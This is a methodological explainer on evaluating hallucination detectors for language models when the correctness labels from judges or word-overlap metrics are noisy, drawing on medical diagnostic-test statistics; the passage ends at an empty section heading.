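# Evaluating hallucination detectors when the correctness labels are themselves noisy

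## Detectors, correctness labels and imperfect reference standards

Large language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores each answer, and the score is meant to be higher when the answer is wrong, so that a user can check doubtful answers or a system can withhold them. Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its scores with correctness labels, which mark each answer in a test set as right or wrong. Careful people could assign these labels, but test sets are large, so another program usually does it. The program or person that assigns the labels is the labeler. Labelers make mistakes, and a detector that was right about an answer is penalized when the label is wrong. Medical statisticians have worked for decades on the same problem, which arises when a new test is evaluated against an older test that is itself fallible.

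*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what a score looks like with an example. The researchers asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open-weight model, what the protein STARD10 does, and it answered that the protein inhibits the mTOR pathway. According to the reference answer, STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, so the model was wrong. When asked again with only the random seed changed, the model linked the protein to the cytoskeleton, then to meiotic recombination, then to the breakdown of fats in the liver.

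Semantic entropy, their detector, turns this scatter into a number. It samples several answers to the question, puts two answers in the same cluster when each implies the other, and computes

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of sampled answers in cluster $c$. (This is the discrete version. The full version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them.) Three answers with three different meanings score ln 3, about 1.10. When the question was which country has fado as its national music, the resampled answers all meant Portugal, and a single cluster scores 0. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question, which puts the ceiling at ln 10, about 2.30. An error that the model repeats every time also scores 0, and they are clear that the method does not catch errors of that kind.

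### The main families of detectors

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts detectors by whether their signal comes from the probabilities of the words, the agreement between repeated answers, the model's internal states, or the model's own assessment of its answer.

The simplest detector uses sequence probability. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each a probability; the product of these is the probability of the whole answer, and a low product counts as a warning. Since every factor is below 1, a long answer looks more doubtful than a short one whatever it contains. Perplexity takes out most of this by averaging over the $L$ tokens of the answer:

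$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_i\right)$$

Semantic entropy belongs with the methods that look for agreement between repeated answers.

Self-reported confidence comes in two common forms. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when a prompt asks whether its answer is correct, and verbalized confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes out. A trained probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts correctness from the model's hidden state, the vector of activations inside the network. Probes are trained on labeled answers, so label errors can affect the probe before it is tested. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) trained one set of probes on labels from a model judge (a language model prompted to say whether an answer is correct) and another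 on labels from a text-overlap rule, and reported them as separate detectors.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) still includes perplexity, P(True) and discrete semantic entropy among its baselines.

### The usual test

*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure as three steps: generate answers, label each one right or wrong, and compute a metric from the scores and labels. The second step can require many labels. Farquhar and colleagues ran six models on 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which produced 12,000 answers. To label them, they gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked it to reply yes or no to whether the two answers meant the same thing. They checked some of these labels by hand.

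The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but counting pairs is an easier way to see what it measures. Take every pair made of one wrong answer and one right answer, and find the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

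Suppose a detector scores two wrong answers 1.10 and 0.50, and three right answers 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If the labeler mistakenly marks the answer that scored 0.50 as right, the only answer still labeled wrong outscores the other four, and the AUROC rises to 1 although the detector has not changed.

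Published differences between detectors are often small enough for label noise to matter. Farquhar and colleagues report a wide gap, with an average AUROC across 30 combinations of dataset and model of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. But when Kang and colleagues compared detectors on 1,000 trivia questions answered by LLaMA-3 8B, four methods that rely on repeated sampling scored between 0.792 and 0.809. The ranking of methods this close together depends heavily on the labels.

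AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halve every score and it stays the same. Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated confidence and the true share of right answers: of the answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Liu and colleagues credit to Guo and colleagues (2017). In practice one sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

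$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their mean confidence. If 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 are right, the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

A semantic entropy of 1.10 is not a probability, so ECE does not apply until someone has fitted a mapping from entropy to confidence. The better mappings that Kang and colleagues list, isotonic regression and a logistic fit, are also estimated from correctness labels.

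### The same problem in medicine

In medicine, the new test is called the index test, and the test it is compared against is the reference standard. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reserve the term "gold standard" for a reference whose sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test finds positive, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test finds negative. A reference that is below 100% on either measure is an imperfect reference standard. Their review covers 209 articles that propose or apply methods for evaluating a test when a gold standard is missing or available for only some patients.

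Stool culture for campylobacter, the most frequent bacterial cause of gastroenteritis, is an example of an imperfect reference standard. The bacteria are fragile and can fail to grow after too long in ordinary air, so some infected patients have a negative culture. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) used a statistical model to infer infection from the pattern of agreement among five tests on samples from 623 patients. They estimated that culture had a sensitivity of 82.1% (95% interval 70.2% to 90.1%) and a specificity near 100%, and that 10.5% of patients were infected. At those rates, culture misses about 19 of the 105 infected people in every 1,000 patients. A flawless new test would detect all 19, but a comparison with culture would count them as false positives.

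The terms carry over as follows.

| Medicine | Hallucination detection |
|---|---|
| Patient | Answer |
| Disease | The answer is wrong |
| Index test | Detector |
| Reference test | Labeler |

The condition to detect is a wrong answer, so the labeler's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong, and its specificity is the share of right answers it marks right. Papers on model judges often define these the other way round. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) codes "correct" as the positive result, and its illustrative judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. With "wrong" as the positive condition, the same judge has sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9. When the judge itself is being evaluated, it naturally becomes the index test, as in the clinical study *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs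 of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), where three physicians are the reference standard.

The harm an imperfect reference does depends on its error rates and on whether it errs on the same patients as the test being evaluated. Two tests are conditionally independent if their results are unrelated among patients with the same true status. A detector and a labeler are conditionally independent if the detector's score is unrelated to the labeler's verdict among the truly wrong answers, and also among the truly right ones.

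*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates the size of the effect with a constructed example. One patient in five is ill, and the reference finds half of the ill and raises no false alarms. When the two tests' errors are conditionally independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is its true value. Its apparent specificity is 82.2%, though the figures imply a true value of 90%, because the new test detects most of the ill patients whom the reference missed and the comparison treats them as healthy. If the two tests' results instead correlate at 0.4 among the ill, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, even though the new test still finds 80% of the ill. It now finds 96% of the ill patients whom the reference also finds and 64% of those the reference misses, and the comparison counts only the first group as ill.

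Tests can make correlated errors because they work in similar ways. Three of the five campylobacter tests rely on immune reactions, some perhaps to the same antigens, and the best-fitting model allowed for correlated errors among those three.

In medicine, repeating a test such as a stool culture takes time and laboratory work, whereas anyone can rerun a model judge for very little money. But the reruns can add little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven open-weight judges. On the part of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

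The labeler may also be built from the same kind of model as the detector, or as the model that wrote the answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model both as judge and inside the detector could inflate the detector's result, although they expect the low error rate of good judges to limit the effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same error as the answering model, which happens most with models from the judge's own provider or family. Choosing a judge from another company may not fully solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which covers judgments of which response is better, errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one.

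### A thousand answers

This example uses a test set of 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, so the prevalence (the true share of wrong answers) is 20%. The labeler's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90.

| | Truly wrong | Truly right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Marked right | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

These two error rates add up to 0.20, which is not especially high. Zhang and Martinez measured sums between 0.09 and 0.18 on the easier part of the benchmark for the five judges with at least 8 billion parameters, and 0.44 and 0.91 for the two smaller judges. Liu and colleagues cite automated labels that were only 85% accurate on popular datasets.

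Sensitivity and specificity are computed down the columns of the table, from the truth to the label. Someone who has only the labels needs the predictive values, which are computed along the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong, 180 out of 260, or 0.692. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of answers marked right that are right, 720 out of 740, or 0.973. So although the labeler is correct on 90% of all answers, about 31% of the answers it marks wrong are right. This happens because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the same 10% error rate produces 80 false alarms among the 800 right answers but only 20 misses among the 200 wrong ones.

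Predictive values therefore change with prevalence even when the labeler stays the same. If 500 of the thousand answers were wrong, PPV and NPV would both be 0.90. With 50 wrong answers, the labeler would mark 140 as wrong, but only 45 of those would be wrong, and PPV would drop to 0.321. As answering models improve and make fewer errors, the same labeler's "wrong" labels become less likely to be correct, unless the questions also get harder.

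In an actual evaluation, the evaluator sees only the totals on the right, 260 and 740, which give an error rate of 26% when the true rate is 20%. The formula in Lee and colleagues implies that a labeler with these two rates overstates the share of wrong answers when the true share is below one half and understates it when the true share is above one half.

In this table, conditional independence means that, apart from chance, the 20 wrong answers the labeler marked correct have the same distribution of detector scores as the 180 it caught, and the 80 right answers it marked wrong have the same distribution as the other 720. If the 20 are popular misconceptions that the answering model repeats in every sample, their semantic entropy is close to 0 and the condition fails. The four cells would be the same whether or not the condition holds, because the table doesn't include detector scores.

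## Choosing how answers are marked right or wrong

Choosing a better labeler, or a task that is easier to label, leaves fewer label errors to deal with later. Evaluators can start by looking for a task where a program can check the answer exactly. Many questions people ask language models can't be checked this way, so the labeler has to compare the answer with a reference answer by counting shared words, measuring similarity of meaning, or giving both texts to a model judge.

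### Tasks with an exact check

Computer code is the most familiar of these tasks. Unit tests run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the known result. The evaluator marks the program right if it passes every test, so two solutions that look nothing alike can both be marked right. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) labeled answers to BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python problems, this way in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. A faulty program can still pass if no test covers the fault, and a sound one can fail if a test is too narrow. The problems can also be too hard for the model. The smaller Qwen2.5 model in the study (7 billion parameters) solved only 7% of them, so its AUROC rests on very few right answers.

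Ielanskyi and colleagues also used COLLIE, a dataset that asks for text that meets conditions on its form, such as a set number of words. A script can check these conditions, but it does not check whether the text is true. A detector that does well on code or constrained text may therefore do badly on factual questions. The study's results give some reason to expect this, since no detector did best on every kind of task.

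Multiple-choice questions cover facts and come with an answer key, but a model taking such a test only picks a letter, while most detectors score a written answer. MCQA-Eval, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by treating each option as if the model had written it. For example, one question in QASC, a set of commonsense questions with eight options each, asks what climate is generally described in terms of, and the options include "sand" and "local weather conditions". The evaluator leaves the options out of the prompt, asks for a short answer, and puts "sand" where the model's answer would go. The probabilities the model gives to the tokens of "sand" then yield a sequence probability or a perplexity. The evaluator repeats this for every option and uses the key to label it right or wrong. For detectors that rely on repeated sampling, the model first answers the question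 several times as usual, and the detector then measures how close each option is to those answers.

Liu and colleagues compared the resulting rankings on QASC with rankings based on labels from GPT-4o-mini, which scored each answer. Answers scoring above a chosen threshold were marked right. At a threshold of 0.9, the six detectors that use the model's probabilities ranked in the same order under both methods, and the order of six sampling-based detectors differed only by a swap of two adjacent detectors. The orders differed more at 0.5 and 0.7, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the three thresholds is the most reliable.

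MCQA-Eval does not test detectors on the model's own errors. A model might never have written "sand", and spotting an answer it would be very unlikely to give is probably easier than spotting a mistake it was inclined to make. Trained probes may instead do worse on this test, since they learned from answers the model did write. The share of wrong answers is also artificial. With one right option in eight, it is 87.5% however accurate the model is. The method does not work for semantic entropy, which depends only on the sampled answers and so gives all eight options the same score. Liu and colleagues offer it as a complement to the usual test and advise against relying on it alone.

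Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, keep the model's own output and restrict the problems instead. Their benchmark, SALT, generates problems that have a single, long correct answer, which the generating program computes in advance. In the six main tasks a model must

- multiply two matrices,
- compute their Kronecker product (every entry of one matrix times every entry of the other),
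- predict the output of a Python function,
- deduce the truth values of variables from logical formulas,
- translate a DNA sequence by a fixed rule,
- list, in order, all the items of some category in a passage.

The model puts its final answer between fixed markers. A script splits the answer into units, such as the entries of a matrix, and compares each with the correct unit in the same position. A unit is marked right only if the two strings are identical, so if the correct entry is 135, both 13 and -135 are wrong. Each unit gets a confidence score, usually from the probabilities of its tokens, and these scores are used to compute AUROC and ECE for single entries or whole rows. The six tasks contain more than 50,000 units, and an evaluator can generate fresh problems so the model cannot rely on memorized answers.

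Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that the models' confidence separated right from wrong rows much better than right from wrong entries. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for entries, which is close to guessing. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but made their confidence a worse guide to which units were wrong. No judge marked the answers, so judge errors cannot explain these results.

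The labels still depend on how a match is defined. Suppose the correct list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model writes 1, 3, 4, 5. Matching by position marks only the first item right, even though the model's only error was leaving out the 2. When Amit and colleagues aligned the sequences to allow for such gaps, measured accuracy rose, most of all on the logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake. That is reasonable for matrices but less so for a list of animals. The strict rule also affects the detector's results, since there is no reason for the model's confidence to be low on the 3, 4 and 5 that the script marks wrong. They mention position effects as one possible reason why confidence ranks single entries so poorly.

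SALT does not test factual recall. Models that do well on it also tend to do well on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But choosing a detector depends on how the detectors rank, and SALT's detector rankings agreed only weakly with MMLU-Pro's. They agreed better with the rankings on AIME, a mathematics competition, where the rank correlation for AUROC was 0.68 when SALT was scored by rows. SALT's ranking is therefore fairly good evidence for evaluators whose systems do calculations, but evaluators of systems that answer factual questions will still need labels for factual answers.

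### Counting shared words

The strictest text comparison is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. Containment accepts any answer that has the reference somewhere inside it. Token F1 gives partial credit. It takes the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference (precision, $P$) and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer (recall, $R$), and combines them:

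$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE, a family of scores from summarization research, and BLEU, from translation research, also measure word overlap. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words. A run of n words is called an n-gram.

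All these scores typically err by marking right answers wrong when their wording differs from the reference. Suppose the question is who painted *Impression, Sunrise*, and the reference is "Claude Monet". The right answer "It was painted by Claude Monet" has a precision of 2/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.5. The wrong answer "Claude Lorrain" has a precision and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is also 0.5. No threshold can therefore separate the two answers. A threshold of 0.3 accepts both, and a threshold of 0.6 rejects both.

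AUROC needs labels that are either right or wrong, so researchers have had to pick a threshold score above which an answer counts as right. Santilli and colleagues found that most evaluations with ROUGE-L used 0.5, the semantic entropy study used 0.3 for token F1, and others used anything from 0.1 to 1.0. They then compared automatic labelers with human judgments on 450 answers, each marked by four annotators. For ROUGE-L F1, agreement with the annotators depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold changed with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. At a bad threshold, the labeler gives nearly every answer the same label.

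ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 did better. It accepts an answer only if the answer contains every word of the reference in order, so it marks both Monet answers correctly. Its weakness is that it would also accept "Claude Monet or Claude Lorrain".

The threshold can also change which detector ranks first. On CoQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, Liu and colleagues found that one sampling-based detector could rank first or last in its group depending on the threshold. Rankings also change with the threshold when GPT-4o-mini scores the answers instead of a word-overlap measure. On QASC, sequence probability then ranked third of six detectors at a threshold of 0.5, fifth at 0.7 and first at 0.9.

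ROUGE-2 and BLEU also suffer from a software fault. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the code most evaluations use returns zero whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than the n-gram, which is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "Canberra", both scores are zero and the answer is marked wrong. Most reference answers in the common question-answering datasets have only one or two words, so this affects a large part of the labels. Yet on two datasets, labels from model judges produced detector rankings closer to those from BLEU and ROUGE-2 than to those from the other ROUGE scores. Two labelers can therefore produce similar rankings even when one is broken, so similar rankings are weak evidence that the labels are good.

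### Similarity of meaning

Embedding methods are meant to recognize paraphrases. Sentence-BERT turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and measures the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. BERTScore does something similar word by word. Both still need a threshold, and Santilli and colleagues found that the choice of threshold affects agreement with human judgments as much for Sentence-BERT as for ROUGE-L F1. A typical error is to accept a wrong answer that is close to the correct one, such as a different year or another painter of the same period, because the two answers can have very similar vectors.

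Other programs learn from examples how to compare answers. BEM learned from human verdicts on whether two answers are equivalent, PEDANTS uses rules from quiz competitions, and AlignScore estimates whether one text supports another. Santilli and colleagues found that AlignScore and prompted model judges were the labelers that agreed most closely with people. But Ielanskyi and colleagues found that AlignScore ranked detectors differently from every other labeler they tried, though they used its smaller version with default settings and think adjustments might help.

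### Model judges

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares model judges with the older methods. It uses answers to trivia and search questions from EVOUNA, a public collection of answers by five systems. Two annotators, who saw only the question and the answer, looked up the facts themselves, and a third settled their disagreements. The annotators marked 272 answers right and 112 wrong, which Feng and colleagues weighted to represent a sample of 998. All the judges ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

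| Labeler | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| Judge, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Lenient error is the average credit a labeler gives to wrong answers, and strict error is the average credit it withholds from right ones. If the labeler only marks answers right or wrong, lenient error is 1 minus its sensitivity to wrong answers, and strict error is 1 minus its specificity.

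Word overlap is far too strict here, while BEM and PEDANTS are mainly too lenient. The judges have much lower total error but tend to be too strict. When most answers are right, this strictness can make many of the "wrong" labels incorrect. For example, if the right-or-wrong judge had the same error rates on 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, it would catch about 195 of the wrong answers but also mark about 158 right answers wrong, so only 55% of its "wrong" labels would be correct.

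Much of the strictness comes from the reference answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled wrong in EVOUNA are factually right, while only about 4% of those labeled right are wrong. Right answers are mislabeled mostly because the list of accepted answers is incomplete or out of date, and a judge given only that list tends to make the same mistakes. On 26 such mislabeled answers from their development data, judges given only the references averaged scores of 0.29 to 0.34, and judges given retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78.

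FactForm, the labeler built by Feng and colleagues, accepts any answer that matches the reference. Otherwise, it relies on a short note from Wikipedia, prepared from the question alone so that the answer cannot influence the search. The judge fills in a fixed form, and a program converts it into a score. FactForm halved the strict error but cost about four times as much as an ordinary judge ($0.0034 versus $0.0008 per answer). The ordinary judge was still more accurate on answers that EVOUNA marks right, so FactForm may not be worth the cost when the reference lists are complete. FactForm's verdicts also changed more when another model replaced DeepSeek.

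In other checks from 2026, judges mostly agreed with people 87% to 93% of the time. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests rarely discussed knowledge, used GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge and had three graduate students mark the answers of four leading models. Agreement was between 90.1% and 93.4%, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was between 0.815 and 0.877. The judge scored all four models slightly higher than the students did, with the largest gap, 2.0 percentage points, for GPT-5.6-Sol itself. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, a much smaller open-weight judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 92.7% of 300 answers.

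*ListQA* (2026), whose questions ask for lists, reports 92.8% agreement on 3,313 list items and a kappa of 0.793, compared with 0.735 for ROUGE with a threshold. Word overlap is therefore not much worse for short items like these. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports the highest agreement, 98% to 100%, but one annotator labeled only 50 answers per model and question type, using the same written guidelines as the judge.

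An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, and this varies between studies. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on questions about statutes, reports 88.3% agreement, but its full table shows that the judge marked 15% of the right answers wrong and only 3% of the wrong answers right. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common error was accepting what people rejected. It agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of the grading points, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. A judge that is strict on one dataset may not be strict on another, so evaluators need to check its verdicts against people's on the dataset they are using.

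### Fixing the labeler before comparing detectors

A researcher can make a detector look better by choosing the labeler, threshold and prompt that favor it. To measure how much this helps, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 detectors ranked in the top three on their question-answering datasets, first using an average over several model judges and then using the labeler and settings that suited that detector best.

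| Detector | Top-three share, average of judges | Top-three share, most favorable labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Minimum token log-probability scores an answer by its least probable token. G-NLL uses the probability of the whole answer when the model always picks the most probable next token, and TokenSAR weights tokens by how much they matter to the meaning. All 14 detectors except TokenSAR gained from the favorable choice of labeler. Even counting the words in the answer, which doesn't estimate uncertainty, ranked in the top three on more than half of the datasets, partly because some labelers' judgments also depend on length.

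This can happen unintentionally. A researcher who tries three thresholds and reports the one at which the new method "works" has done the same search on a smaller scale.

The choice of prompt also affects how well model judges mark answers. On COLLIE, where a script supplies the true labels, Ielanskyi and colleagues tested whether approximate labelers rank the detectors correctly, and most struggled. One of their prompts, from the semantic entropy study, asks whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. This doesn't suit COLLIE, where two texts can both satisfy the conditions and have nothing else in common. Their other prompt calls the references "example answers" and asks whether the proposed answer is correct. Only the largest judges with this second prompt produced a ranking that correlated with the exact one. COLLIE is unusually hard for any method that compares answers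 with a reference. The judges would probably have done better on trivia, but trivia questions have no script to check their labels against.

The evaluator should therefore fix the labeler, its prompt and its threshold before looking at any detector's results. For a judge, this includes the model version, the sampling temperature and the rule for reading the reply (Ielanskyi and colleagues counted any reply containing "yes" as marking the answer right). If a threshold is unavoidable, the evaluator should choose the one that best reproduces human verdicts on a separate set of answers from the same dataset. The evaluator should also decide in advance whether to average over several judges.

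Feng and colleagues froze FactForm, scored and sealed all 998 answers, and only then had people label some of them. They had already written down the criteria for success. Because companies can change a hosted model without notice, they also recorded the system identifier that came with every DeepSeek reply.

### Refusals and partly right answers

When a model says that it doesn't know, its response is neither right nor wrong in the ordinary sense, because it has failed to answer but has claimed nothing false. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors that work across models, labels a response truthful if it agrees with the reference or is an explicit refusal, and a hallucination if it gives any other answer. In the convention used here, a refusal then counts as right. Feng and colleagues leave refusals unlabeled, and a third option is to count them as failures.

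Whether refusals count as right or wrong can change AUROC a great deal. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.75 on the 80 real answers but gives the refusals the lowest scores. This can easily happen with semantic entropy, since ten refusals to the same question form a single cluster. If refusals count as right, every wrong answer scores above them and AUROC rises to 0.81. If they count as wrong, they score below every right answer and AUROC falls to 0.375, which is worse than guessing.

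Feng and colleagues compared recalibrated confidence with the model's raw confidence on fresh questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and a label of 0 or 1. With refusals excluded, recalibration worsened the score by 0.017, and the 95% interval included zero. With 32 refusals counted as failures, recalibration worsened it by 0.051, and the interval no longer included zero.

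Counting refusals as wrong is hard to defend when evaluating a hallucination detector, because a refusal contains no false claim to detect. Deng and colleagues' rule fits the definition of a hallucination, but it can reward a detector for recognizing refusals, which a search for "I don't know" would also do. The safest option is to report AUROC on the answers that make a claim as the main result, together with the number of refusals, and to give the result under Deng and colleagues' rule as a secondary figure.

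This requires a labeler that can distinguish refusals from other answers. The judge prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* has a separate category for refusals, and so does the one in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The sorting is error-prone. In the second study, GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator agreed on whether the model had abstained in only 84% of cases, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements GPT-4o-mini labeled the answer a refusal and the human did not. An answer that hedges and then names a candidate is easy to mislabel, so the guidelines should say that it counts as an attempt.

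Judges can also return "cannot judge" instead of marking an answer right or wrong. In Feng and colleagues' development data, between 79% and 89% of the answers with this verdict were right. Dropping these answers removes mostly right ones from the test set, and probably the less clear-cut ones. The evaluator should report how many there were, or have a person mark them.

Partly right answers also need a written rule. Feng and colleagues' annotators accepted an answer if it addressed the question and contained no material factual error. The prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* also rules out responses that pair the right answer with a conflicting one, such as "Claude Monet or Claude Lorrain". True but vague answers, such as "in the 1870s" when the reference gives a year, are harder to mark. Many of the errors in *Beyond Case Law* where the judge was too strict may be of this kind, since it tended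 to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified, while people accepted them. Stating in the prompt how specific an answer must be could remove some of that disagreement.

When an answer contains several claims or items, labeling each one separately avoids the problem of a single verdict, provided that the detector can also score each one. *ListQA* and SALT both do this. Another option is graded credit. When its note does not settle the matter, FactForm gives 0.85 to an answer that is less specific than the reference and 0.6 to one that covers only some of the requested items. But AUROC needs binary labels, so graded credit still requires a threshold, which the evaluator must fix in advance.

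## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

After settling on a labeler, the evaluator needs to know how often it errs on this test set. Experts therefore label some of the answers that the labeler has already marked. These answers form the validation sample, which the evaluator uses to estimate the labeler's sensitivity and specificity.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest design is to have experts label a random sample of the test set used to compare the detectors. The sample should exclude answers used to tune the judge's prompt or threshold, since the judge will probably look more accurate on them than on new ones. The experts should not see the judge's label or the detector's score, because someone who knows that the judge marked an answer wrong may go looking for a fault.

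The number of wrong answers in the sample limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate sensitivity. Estimating a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within five percentage points takes about 140 wrong answers. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a random sample needs about 700 answers to contain that many.

The experts will be unable to decide whether some answers are correct, and dropping those answers can bias the estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) suggests computing everything twice when a medical test gives unclear results, counting them once as positive and once as negative. Evaluators can likewise count the undecided answers once as correct and once as incorrect.

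### Why an agreement rate is not enough

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model generates any text, whether it will hallucinate when answering a question about an image. GPT-4 supplied the correctness labels. Three experts independently labeled 200 examples, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 194 (97%).

A 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ answers, known as the score interval, is

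$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The 95% confidence interval for 194 out of 200 runs from about 94% to 99%. This is only approximate because it assumes a simple random sample, and Kogilathota and colleagues stratified theirs.

The interval doesn't distinguish between the kinds of error GPT-4 could have made in the other six cases, and the difference matters a lot when wrong answers are rare. GPT-4 marked about 11% of the answers in this study as hallucinated. Suppose 22 of the 200 were truly wrong. If all six disagreements were wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, it caught only 16 of the 22, a sensitivity of 73%. If all six were right answers that it rejected, its sensitivity was 100%, but 6 of its 28 "wrong" labels were false. Agreement is 97% in both cases. Missed errors may be more likely, because the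 study used lenient criteria to keep false positives down.

The FDA guidance has a medical example with almost the same agreement rate. A test agrees with the reference standard on 212 of 220 patients, or 96.4%. Its specificity is 168/169, or 99.4%, with an interval of 96.7% to 99.9%. But its sensitivity is only 44/51, or 86.3%, with a wider interval of 74.3% to 93.2% because only 51 patients were ill. The FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as both fractions and percentages, with 95% intervals, and discourages using overall agreement or Cohen's kappa alone.

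*Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016) shows that a single summary figure can be badly misleading. At a prevalence of 20%, a test with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.75 has an overall agreement with the truth of 0.77. A test with sensitivity 0.05 and specificity 0.95 has the same overall agreement, but it is useless because it comes out positive for 5% of the ill and 5% of the healthy.

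Kappa would identify the useless test, but it can't distinguish a labeler with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.82 from one with sensitivity 0.99 and specificity 0.68. When 20% of the answers are wrong, both have a kappa of about 0.45, although the first misses 30% of the wrong answers and the second misses 1%. Kappa also changes with prevalence. The labeler in the running example, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.90, has a kappa of 0.43 when 5% of the answers are wrong, 0.72 when 20% are, and 0.80 when half are.

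### Checking some answers more than others

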